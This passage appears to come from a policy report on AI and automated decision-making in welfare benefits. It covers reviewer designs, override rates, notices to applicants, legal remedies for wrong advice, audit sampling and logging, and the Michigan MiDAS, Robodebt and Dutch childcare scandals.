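In one design, reviewers judge the case before they see the AI output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged fictional defendants and received supposed AI advice either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when it came first. This is fairly direct evidence for the design, although the participants were not officials deciding real cases.

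Judging a case before seeing the AI's suggestion takes longer, because the reviewer has to assess the whole case, and it protects an applicant only if the reviewer's own view is sound. The caseworkers in Los Angeles were right on most easy questions without help, so they might have rejected more wrong suggestions on those questions if they had written down an answer first. On hard questions, where they scored 22%, their first answer would usually have been wrong.

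There is a clear rationale for showing the reviewer a specific discrepancy instead of a verdict, but little direct evidence that it helps. Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumed that reviewers correct more errors this way and did not measure whether they do. A reviewer who goes straight to the income entry may also overlook a missing rent deduction.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest a similar aid for chatbots, which would quote the policy manual word for word so that a caseworker can verify the quotations. They are studying whether this improves accuracy. They are more cautious about general warnings, which have had limited effect in earlier research and may reduce trust in correct answers. Confidence scores may not improve accuracy either when the person and the model make similar mistakes.

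Planted test cases are files with known errors that the agency mixes into a reviewer's normal work. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. One reason to plant cases is that people tend to miss what they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people looking at simulated baggage missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of an accurate AI system may have the same problem, because nearly every file they open is correct.

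Planted cases also let the agency measure directly what share of errors its reviewers catch. The test needs a reasonably large number of cases. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. The errors should resemble those the system really makes, and the agency must use invented or closed cases so that no family receives a letter because of the test.

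A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 40 of 100 errors in the AI output, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16. But if 30 of the errors are so convincing that everyone who sees the output misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 10 of the other 70, both will miss about 31. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing either the output or the colleague's view. This doubles the staff time, so it makes most sense for large debts and accusations of fraud.

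A limit on cases per hour is the simplest way to protect reviewers' time. The Colorado results give it some indirect support, because officials did better work without a backlog, though the lack of a backlog may not have been the reason. A limit also does not ensure that reviewers use the extra time, and it lengthens the queue unless the agency adds staff. But it requires managers to be honest about how much checking they expect. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do six an hour, so an agency that schedules sixty is not allowing enough time.

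Judging first has the best experimental support of these designs, but none has been proved in a benefits office. An agency that can make only one change should start with planted cases, because it could also use them to measure whether any later change improved its reviewers' work.

### Why an override rate cannot be read alone

The override rate is easy to calculate from ordinary records. In 2019 the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions might count as solely automated. But good reviewers would probably also agree routinely with a system that is nearly always right.

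Suppose that three offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 20 of them.

| | Accurate system, good review | Inaccurate system, weak review | Accurate system, harmful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 134 | 40 |

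With the accurate system and good review, reviewers correct 90% of the errors and do little damage, so 2% is healthy. The same 2% is alarming with the inaccurate system, because reviewers correct only 12% of the errors and 134 people get the wrong decision. The harmful review doubles the errors from 20 to 40, so the applicants would have been better off without it.

To tell these offices apart, an agency has to check both the cases where reviewers accepted the AI output and those where they changed it. Experienced staff could decide a random sample of the accepted cases again without seeing the AI output. In a sample of 100, they would find about 13 errors in the office with the inaccurate system and usually none in the office with good review. The office with harmful review would have only about two errors in such a sample, too few to identify it reliably. Checking its 20 overrides would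 identify it, because all of them were mistakes.

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. The caseworkers in Los Angeles said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement barely depended on the chatbot's accuracy. An office with the same habits would override about 30% of recommendations whether its system was excellent or poor.

The override rate also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time overall but sends reviewers only its doubtful cases, a fifth of which are wrong. If reviewers override 2% of these cases, they miss at least nine out of ten of the errors in them. Comparing that 2% with the system's overall error rate of 2% would wrongly suggest that reviewers catch every error.

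Agencies should also count overrides in each direction separately. Reviewers worried about the payment error rate might change 20 approvals into refusals and no refusals into approvals, and the total would not show this. Setting a target for overrides would make the total even less useful, since a reviewer could meet the target by reversing correct recommendations.

Comparing reviewers with their colleagues is more informative, provided the agency assigns cases at random. If most reviewers override about 2% of cases and one has overridden none in 500, when ten would be typical, this is very unlikely to be chance. A supervisor should then check whether that reviewer has been opening the files.

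## What the applicant is told and paid before the decision

While a reviewer works through the file, most of what the mother knows about her claim comes from messages that software can write. If she reads in one that she is not eligible, she may stop looking for her payslip or skip the interview, even though nobody has refused her claim.

### A screening result, a status update and a notice

Screening results, status updates and notices of determination need different contents. A screening result estimates whether someone might qualify, usually before she applies. A status update reports how far an applicant's claim has progressed, and a notice of determination gives the competent authority's decision.

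| | Screening result | Status update | Notice of determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The competent authority, which has no claim yet | The competent authority, which has not decided yet | The authority that made the decision |
| Outcome | An estimate, with the facts and limits behind it | None | Grant or refusal, with amount, period and reasons |
| What is missing | Facts the tool did not ask about | Each outstanding document or interview | Nothing, unless the decision sets a condition |
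| Date that matters | Today, if benefits run from the filing date | When the documents and the decision are due | The last day to appeal |
| Human contact | Someone who can take an application | Someone who can see the file | The same, plus sources of legal help |
| Must leave out | "You are not eligible"; appeal rights | Any forecast of the outcome; appeal rights | Wording that makes the decision sound tentative |

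Appeal rights belong only in the notice. Before a determination, the applicant has no refusal to appeal, and mentioning appeal rights makes an estimate look like a refusal.

For SNAP, federal rules set much of the notice's content. According to the Connecticut Department of Social Services, an approval must give the benefit amount and period, a name and number for questions, the right to a hearing and the availability of legal services, and a refusal must give the reason. These letters are hard to write well, and the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *FNS Notice Improvement Guidance* acknowledges that state workers struggle with notices of adverse action as much as recipients do.

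States also send status updates, though not always good ones. Under the Mississippi Administrative Code's *Certification Notices*, an applicant must receive a notice of eligibility, denial or pending status within thirty days. The pending notice explains what the household must still do and warns that the state will deny the claim if the household does not do it within sixty days of filing (Mississippi Administrative Code, 2022). But the state sends this notice whatever the reason for the delay. If the file is only waiting for a reviewer, the household has nothing left to do, and the state should say so in the notice.

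The message should give the filing date that the agency has recorded. The Connecticut Department of Social Services' *Application Process* explains that an online application sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday counts as filed on Monday. An applicant who doesn't know this will count her deadlines from the wrong day.

Telling applicants to call helps only if they can get through. Missouri's letter to SNAP applicants correctly told them to call for their interview within five days of applying, but many could not reach anyone. Daw and colleagues report that some of the people who sued the state had called ten to twenty times without getting through, and that callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue.

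### Rewriting "You are not eligible"

Suppose that the mother applied for SNAP on 3 March and has now sent both payslips. The software calculates a monthly income of $3,010, compares it with the assumed ceiling of $2,960, and sends her this text:

> You are not eligible for SNAP. Your income is too high.

An accurate message would be longer:

> We have not decided your SNAP claim. A worker at the state SNAP agency will decide it by 2 April. Your payslips come to $3,010 a month if you work the extra shifts every month, which is above the $2,960 income limit we are checking. We need to know whether you expect the extra shifts to continue. We also need to interview you, so please call 555-0100 by 20 March. You can tell the worker about your shifts then. You can call the same number to speak to a person about anything else. We have your application of 3 March, so you do not need to apply again.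 Your children's health coverage is a separate claim. We will send you a letter when we have decided your SNAP claim.

The first sentence removes the false claim that someone has refused her. The second names the body with the power to decide and gives the last day of the thirty-day limit, so she can tell when the agency is late. Showing the calculation instead of the conclusion lets her correct mistakes. Only she knows that the software has treated one busy fortnight as her normal pay, and she would have no reason to mention it if she were told only "your income is too high".

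The interview request tells her what is missing and when it is due, and she can reach a person at the number given. Repeating the filing date matters because an applicant who thinks her claim has failed may reapply and get a later date. The line about the children keeps her from abandoning a claim that would succeed at either income. The message promises a letter but omits the outcome and appeal rights, which belong in the notice.

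The message makes it easier to guess which answer would get her approved, and an official worried about fraud might object to that. But the income limit is public, and the worker can ask her employer about the shifts. Hiding the calculation mainly disadvantages honest applicants who do not know which facts matter.

### Wrong advice in American law

Accurate wording matters even more in the United States because a claimant usually cannot hold the federal government to mistaken advice. *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a woman who asked a Social Security field worker in June 1974 whether she could get mother's insurance benefits, which go to a parent caring for a dead worker's child. After about fifteen minutes, he told her no. According to the dissent, he thought her divorce ruled her out, although Congress had changed that rule a year and a half earlier.

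The claimant left without filing the written application that the law required. The official's manual instructed him to recommend filing one, but he had not. When she learned in 1975 that she was eligible, she applied and received the maximum twelve months of back payments. She also sought payments for the twelve months before their conversation, which she could have received if she had applied that day. The Court refused, holding that the manual had no legal force and that she could have corrected the mistake at any time by applying. Justice Marshall wrote in dissent that people who do not know the rules inevitably give such preliminary advice great weight.

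Hansen was wrongly told she was ineligible, while Charles Richmond was wrongly told he could earn more than the law allowed and keep his benefits. Richmond, the claimant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), was a former Navy welder with a disability pension. When he asked how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing the pension, a Navy personnel specialist gave him a rule that Congress had repealed in 1982 and an official form that still stated it. He took overtime, earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

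The Court held that he could not receive the money, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when a statute authorises them, and the statute excluded him. If officials' mistakes could bind the government, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had refused to provide. The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in a case that does not involve public money. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the constitutional argument was irrelevant, since Congress had already funded the pensions and the dispute was only about the rules for paying them.

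The majority also feared that liability would make agencies give less advice, which would hurt poor people most because they cannot pay for private advice. The government could not expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees. This excuse is weaker for software, because an agency can test an online tool before launch and correct every copy at once. But a single outdated rule could mislead everyone who uses the tool, so the potential liability is much larger.

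Congress partly fixed the *Hansen* problem in 1989. Under the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, if someone did not apply because an employee misinformed her, the agency can treat her later application as filed on the day of the wrong advice, or on the day she met the other conditions if that came later. For example, a widow who waits from 60 to 62 to apply because an employee told her she had to can recover the two years of benefits.

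The rule is hard to apply to chatbots because the misinformation must come from an employee acting officially, in answer to a specific question about eligibility. The Social Security Administration's *Misinformation* (2023) excludes wrong information from another government agency and general information on the website. Neither text mentions AI. A claimant might succeed if the chatbot answered questions about her own circumstances and the agency kept a record. Her own statement is not enough evidence, so an agency that offers a chatbot should let people save the conversation. The rule covers Social Security and Supplemental Security Income, not SNAP. SNAP benefits normally start from the application date, so if the mother is wrongly told she is ineligible and applies two months later as a result, she will probably lose two months of food benefits.

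### A letter that was not a decision

An agency can also deny that it made a decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. He received a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him he still owed most of the interest.

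The official had typed some details into a template, and the computer generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. He had not considered the request to waive the interest, partly because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority. All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the debt. But the majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the mental process was missing here. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a person can make a decision without intending its content, and noted that nothing had warned the taxpayer that the letter was a mistake.

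The majority accepted that people might see the result as unfair but thought such cases would probably be rare. That was more plausible for template letters in 2014 than it is for letters that a language model drafts and a busy official approves without reading. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). The taxpayer raised his contract and reliance arguments too late, so the case does not settle whether they would have helped him.

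Australian law treats a computer program's decision on a benefit claim as the Secretary's own, which should prevent many disputes over whether a decision was made. Where no similar law exists, an applicant may receive a refusal letter even though nobody has decided her claim. Her claim is still open, which is good for her, but she may not know it, and a tribunal might tell her that there is nothing to appeal.

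### Written assurances in Germany and the EU

German law gives a claimant more protection. Under section 34 of the tenth book of the Social Code, the competent authority can promise in writing to make a particular decision later. A signed letter may count as such a promise, but a chatbot's statement that "you should qualify" does not. The promise binds the authority unless the facts or the law change so much that it would not have made the promise, or could not lawfully have made it.

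German social courts have also developed a remedy for bad advice, the *Herstellungsanspruch* (restoration claim). If a social authority breaches its duty to advise someone about her rights and she loses a benefit as a result, it must put her in the position she would have been in with correct advice, as far as a lawful decision can. The authority can treat a late application as timely, so Hansen would probably have won in Germany, but Richmond probably would not have, because a lawful decision could not ignore what he had earned. Since the remedy depends on the duty to advise, a wrong answer from the authority's own chatbot could plausibly count as a breach.

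EU law protects legitimate expectations when an authorised source has given someone precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. An estimate that states its conditions will usually fail this test. An assurance that contradicts the applicable law does not create a protected expectation either, so an applicant who is wrongly told they qualify will find it hard to enforce that answer.

### People who never apply

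None of these remedies helps someone who believes a wrong screening result and never learns that it was wrong. Suppose 10,000 people use an online calculator and 6,000 of them qualify, but it wrongly tells 10% of those 6,000 that they do not. If half of these 600 people give up, 300 eligible people never apply. The tool looks harmless because these 300 people do not appear in the agency's refusals, appeals or payment error rate.

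No published study appears to have followed people after a benefits calculator or chatbot wrongly told them they did not qualify. The closest evidence is a trial of the opposite message, which Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo report in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). It involved older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but were not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those who received no letter enrolled, compared with 11% of those whose letter told them that they probably qualified and how to apply, and 18% of those who were also offered help. If an encouraging estimate can have this effect, a discouraging one probably matters too, though the trial did not test that.

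AI systems can misclassify eligible applicants as ineligible. The best system on the BeNYfits benchmark missed a third of the cases that qualified, and even a newer model cannot account for facts missing from its input.

SNAP's rules on filing limit how far a state may rely on a screening tool. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a state may not deny or interfere with a household's right to apply in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires the form to tell households plainly, on or near the front page, that they may file immediately. According to the Alabama Department of Human Resources, the state's offices must encourage people to file on the day they first make contact. Making people complete a calculator before they can reach the form would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

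A negative screening result should therefore state the fact it is based on and link directly to the application. Some people will then file hopeless claims, which wastes their time and lengthens the queue for others. Stating the reason reduces this, because someone whose income is three times the limit can see that she won't qualify. The agency could also measure how often negative results are wrong by offering a full assessment to a random sample of people who received one.

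### An AI telephone agent for Medi-Cal

Software can send useful messages without commenting on eligibility. Kern Family Health Care, a health plan in California, has used an AI telephone agent called "Angelica" since late 2025, according to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. Angelica calls members who are due to renew their coverage under Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme. It speaks more than 30 languages and books appointments with the plan's staff, who help members complete their forms. County officials then decide whether each person still qualifies.

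The plan has spent about $370,000 on the software, which has made more than 800,000 calls to its 387,000 members. The plan estimates that having employees make the same number of calls would have cost $2.4 million. Its renewal rate in April was 94.9%, but the article does not compare this with the rate among members the software did not call, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. The state pays the plan to cover its members, so the plan has a reason to keep people enrolled. A contractor paid to reduce a state's costs might design the calls differently.

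One member told KFF Health News that the call was easy, though the plan had introduced her to the reporter. It took her a minute to realise she was not speaking to a person. An AI agent with a human name should tell people at the start of the call that it is an AI and cannot decide their claim.

Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires those who use a high-risk system from Annex III to inform people when it makes or helps make decisions about them, even if they never interact with it. The duty would cover a model that only recommends an outcome on the mother's claim, and it starts with the other high-risk duties in December 2027. The article does not specify when to inform her. A sentence in the first status update would let her correct the facts before the model's output influenced anyone, while a notice in the refusal letter would come too late for that.

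### Paying before the decision

Even applicants who are kept well informed may need food or medicine before their claim is decided, so some programmes pay provisionally. Under Medicaid's presumptive eligibility, a hospital or another approved body, such as a clinic or a school, can give someone temporary coverage using basic information about their income and household. Any hospital that takes part in Medicaid may choose to do this if it follows the state's procedures. The state decides whether to offer the option to other bodies.

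Suppose one of the children falls ill and a hospital finds the child presumptively eligible on 3 March. Coverage starts that day and ends on 30 April, the last day of the following month, unless the mother files a full Medicaid application by then. If she does, coverage continues until the state decides. The hospital may not delegate the power to find a child presumptively eligible, so its software can do the calculation but cannot make the finding. If the hospital finds that the child does not qualify, it must explain why and tell the mother that she may still apply to the state.

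If the state later refuses the full claim, the state and federal governments bear the cost of the temporary coverage, and the family does not have to repay it. Granting presumptive eligibility carelessly is therefore expensive, and hospitals have a reason to grant it because they get paid. A state can disqualify a hospital that does not meet its standards. But for the family, a wrong provisional approval does much less harm than a wrong refusal, so presumptive eligibility is one of the better uses for quick software, provided that the hospital checks the results.

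Regulation 987/2009 provides for two kinds of provisional benefit for people with links to several EU countries. Under Article 7, someone who qualifies for a benefit can ask for a provisional award if the institution lacks the information from another country that it needs to calculate the exact amount. The institution bases the award on the information it has. Under Article 6, if institutions disagree about which of them must pay, the one where the person lives normally makes provisional payments, with no fixed end date, until they settle the dispute. After a month, they can take the dispute to a commission of government representatives, which then has six months to try to reconcile them.

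Suppose Austria disputes that it has priority for the family with a mother in Slovakia and a father in Austria. Slovakia, where the children live, pays its €120 a month in the meantime. If Austria accepts after five months that it should have paid €300 a month, it owes €1,500. It sends €600 of this to Slovakia and €900 to the family. The institutions bear the administrative cost of the mistake, and the family loses only the use of the money while it waits. However, if someone has received more in total than any country owes her, an institution may recover the excess.

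SNAP's nearest equivalent to temporary Medicaid coverage is the seven-day service for households close to destitution. The state must verify the applicant's identity, but it may postpone other proof if getting it would delay the first benefits. If the household turns out not to have qualified, the state can demand the money back. For a poor family, such a payment is therefore closer to a loan, and the state should make clear in the accompanying message that the family may have to repay it.

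## Audits, appeals and the failures they exposed

Families rarely complain when they receive too much, and those whom software wrongly refuses may never learn that they qualified. An agency that waits for complaints, or looks only at the cases its software flags, therefore cannot tell whether its review steps work. It has to check cases that nobody has questioned and keep records of what happened in each one.

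### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

Suppose an agency approves 10,000 claims a month. Its software flags 500 of them, and reviewers find errors in 400. Most of the flags are correct, but they don't show how many of the other 9,500 approvals are wrong. If 1% are wrong, the software has missed 95 errors and caught 81% of all errors. If 10% are wrong, it has missed 950 and caught only 30%. The sums that Michigan and Nevada have announced for their SNAP tools are compatible with either catch rate.

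To find out, the agency has to draw a random sample of the unflagged cases and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the AI output. Suppose they review 300 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate is 1%, the probability that a sample of 300 cases is clean, with no errors, is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample of this size is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases in a clean sample gives approximately the same bound.

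A bound of 1% still allows 95 wrong approvals a month. To lower it to 0.1%, staff would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding an error. If they find one error in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error in the sample. If they find only 80%, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.25%. No reviewer can find an undisclosed cash job from the file alone, so the audit should include interviews, as federal quality control does in SNAP. The sample should also include extra cases from small groups. If only 30 of the 300 applicants have irregular earnings, a clean result for them is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

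The agency needs to audit separate samples of refusals and of cases it closed because a document never arrived. A person should already have reviewed these cases, so auditing them also tests that person's work. The auditors must apply the law itself, because if they follow an unlawful instruction from their agency, they will confirm every wrong decision that the instruction produces.

### A log that can reconstruct one case

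When an audit finds an error, someone has to work out where it entered the case. The handover record describes a file at the moment of transfer, while a log records events in order. For the mother with two payslips, it would need to cover at least these:

| Event | What the agency records | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A document arrives | The image and the time of arrival | Did the agency have the second payslip when it decided? |
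| A language model reads it | The model version, instructions and full output, linked to the place in the image | Did the model copy $1,460 correctly? |
| The rules engine runs | The entries, the rule version and each step of the sum | Did it multiply by 2 or by 2.15? |
| Software applies the triggers | The result of every trigger, including those that did not fire | Why did nobody review the case? |
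| A person reviews the case | Who it was, which documents they opened and for how long, what AI output they saw, and their reasons | Did the reviewer look at the payslips? |
| The agency sends a notice | The exact text, the address or account, and any returned post | Did she receive the reasons in time to appeal? |

A rules engine should give the same result when staff run it again, but a language model may give a different one. The model's supplier may also have withdrawn the version used, so the agency has to store the original output. A simple way to test the log is to ask a colleague who has never seen the case to explain the outcome from it.

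The log must also show which steps were taken by people and which by software. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state used to detect unemployment fraud, put the word "batch" beside each step it took automatically, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The agency's witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against claimant Kristen Mendyk. But those steps were marked "batch" and had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without these entries, Mendyk would have found it hard to show that no examiner had made the findings.

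The EU's AI Act requires agencies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is too short for benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to defend themselves over payments made years earlier. An agency should keep the log for as long as it can reclaim the money. Years of stored payslips and medical letters are a privacy risk, but the agency can restrict access to them once it has closed the case.

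### What the payment error rate and appeals leave out

SNAP's payment error rate leaves out wrongful refusals, so a state could wrongly deny 1,000 eligible families $300 a month each, or $3.6 million a year, without raising the rate. Reviewers check refusals and closures in a separate sample, which produces the "case and procedural error rate", but the new cost-sharing law does not use this rate. It counts defective notices as well as wrongful refusals, so it does not show how many eligible families a state turned away.

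Appeals cover even less. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports on fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. In another 62,784, the accused person had not appealed, and the agency reversed about 70% of these on review. Only about 7% of the cases had therefore gone through an appeal, and the rest included some 44,000 wrong findings.

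The success rate of appeals can also understate how often decisions are wrong. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions. Fraud findings that nobody appealed were wrong far more often than this figure would suggest, even though people with strong cases seem more likely to appeal. The 41% covers all kinds of decision, however, so it is not directly comparable with the fraud review.

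### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan commissioned MiDAS when money was short. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. MiDAS began operating in October 2013. The federal court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed logic trees, or fixed sequences of rules.

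When an employer's wage report did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If she did not answer, the system recorded that she had intentionally deceived the agency. Some of the multiple-choice options led to the same finding even when she denied intending to deceive. After 30 days without an appeal, MiDAS demanded payment, and if she did not pay, it intercepted her tax refunds. The agency could then take part of her wages.

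The questionnaire did not warn claimants that failing to respond would count as fraud. Many questionnaires concerned benefits that had ended months or years before, so they went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer opened. The agency charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 for benefits it said she should not have received, plus a $28,380 penalty.

Many accusations came from averaging a quarter's wages over all thirteen weeks. Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. His wages average $600 a week, so he appears to have hidden earnings in seven weeks when he had none. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals to this practice in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases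 with some staff involvement.

The final review separated cases the computer had decided alone from those it had passed to an investigator. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings in the first group and 44% of the 22,589 in the second. The investigators' cases may have been different to begin with, so this gap does not measure how much the investigators helped. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier partial review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

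Even so, 44% is a terrible result for cases that a person had handled. The computer-only cases had no human review step. The others did, but staff could decide them by the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer. Fraud depends on intent, which neither MiDAS nor an official who followed the trees could assess. The state's consultant, CSG, had suggested that an examiner review each decision the system recommended, but the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree.

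Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The accusation and the penalty were wrong in their cases, though they may still have owed the overpayment. This does not excuse the system, since the penalty could be four times the overpayment.

Several people had a chance to stop the automated fraud findings. The later summary-judgment ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, records that an agency lawyer said he had advised against the fraud logic trees and nobody had listened. The director switched off the automatic findings around August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. When the U.S. Department of Labor warned her the next month that an automated system may not determine fraud, she replied that staff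 had found no such limit in the regulations. The state also had a financial reason not to look closely. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement, which the State of Michigan (2022) announced in October 2022 and a court approved in January 2024. Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, out of roughly 40,000 people accused. The number is small partly because the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Michigan Public reports that more than 1,000 people had declared bankruptcy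 because they could not pay. State law now prohibits fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified.

### Robodebt and the unlawful average

Australia made the same mistake with yearly figures. Its Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the system divided the yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match the reported income. A student who earned A$26,000 from July to December and then claimed benefits until June would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year.

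Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, a figure that probably covers a wider group.

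No official reviewed the mismatch before it became a debt. But an official told to check the software's work would have found that it divided by 26 correctly, because the error was in the policy. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the inquiry found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules on calculating income. Australian law allowed a computer to make the department's decisions, but neither a computer nor an official could lawfully make them this way. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

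Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the Robodebt scheme stayed in place until 2019. Each decision cancelled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal to get a ruling that would have bound it in other cases. An agency that loses an appeal because its method is unlawful should stop using that method for everyone until a higher court has settled the question.

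The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019 and reduced the existing ones to zero in 2020. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal had done nothing to hinder the scheme. Her 57 recommendations included closer oversight of automated decisions. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that she also recommended telling people when they are subject to such decisions.

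### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications officials should examine. The model gave parents without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

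In the Netherlands, unlike in Michigan and Australia, a person examined the cases the software selected. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials were not told why an application had scored highly, only that the model had rated it suspicious. This made it harder to examine the application fairly.

Officials, not the model, set the debts, under a harsh interpretation of the law. A parent who had received €10,000 could have to repay all of it if she could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the costs. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Separate anti-fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents because the teams suspected the parents' childcare agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such investigation.

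A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020) that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

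The three cases needed different remedies, which is easy to miss when all of them are called algorithm scandals. Michigan needed officials who were free to ask whether a claimant had meant to deceive. Australia needed someone to compare the policy with the statute and act on the answer. Switching off the Dutch authority's model would have ended one form of discrimination, but officials would still have demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. A random sample would have helped most in the Netherlands, by showing how often parents with low scores made the same mistakes. In Michigan, about 17 of 20 randomly chosen computer findings would have been wrong, but auditors who followed the agency's logic trees would have approved all 20.

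### A hearing before benefits stop

In the United States, the main constitutional protection against wrongly losing a benefit comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had given welfare recipients seven days' notice before stopping their payments. Recipients could object in writing but got a full hearing only after the payments stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because someone whose payments stop by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting. Recipients must receive timely notice with reasons, and be able to speak in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must base the decision on the evidence presented at the hearing and state the reasons for it.

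The Court did not extend this to every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Under this test, an unreliable automated system should strengthen the case for a hearing before payments stop, but a claimant will struggle to prove the risk of error if the agency has never measured it.

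*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces a hearing decision that shows how benefits can continue during an appeal. On 30 June 2020, San Diego County told a man that his food benefits would end on 31 July because his wages and unemployment benefit together exceeded the income limit. He requested a hearing on 6 July and kept his food benefits while he waited. The hearing took place on 16 September, and the decision went against him, so he might have to repay the benefits he had received after July.

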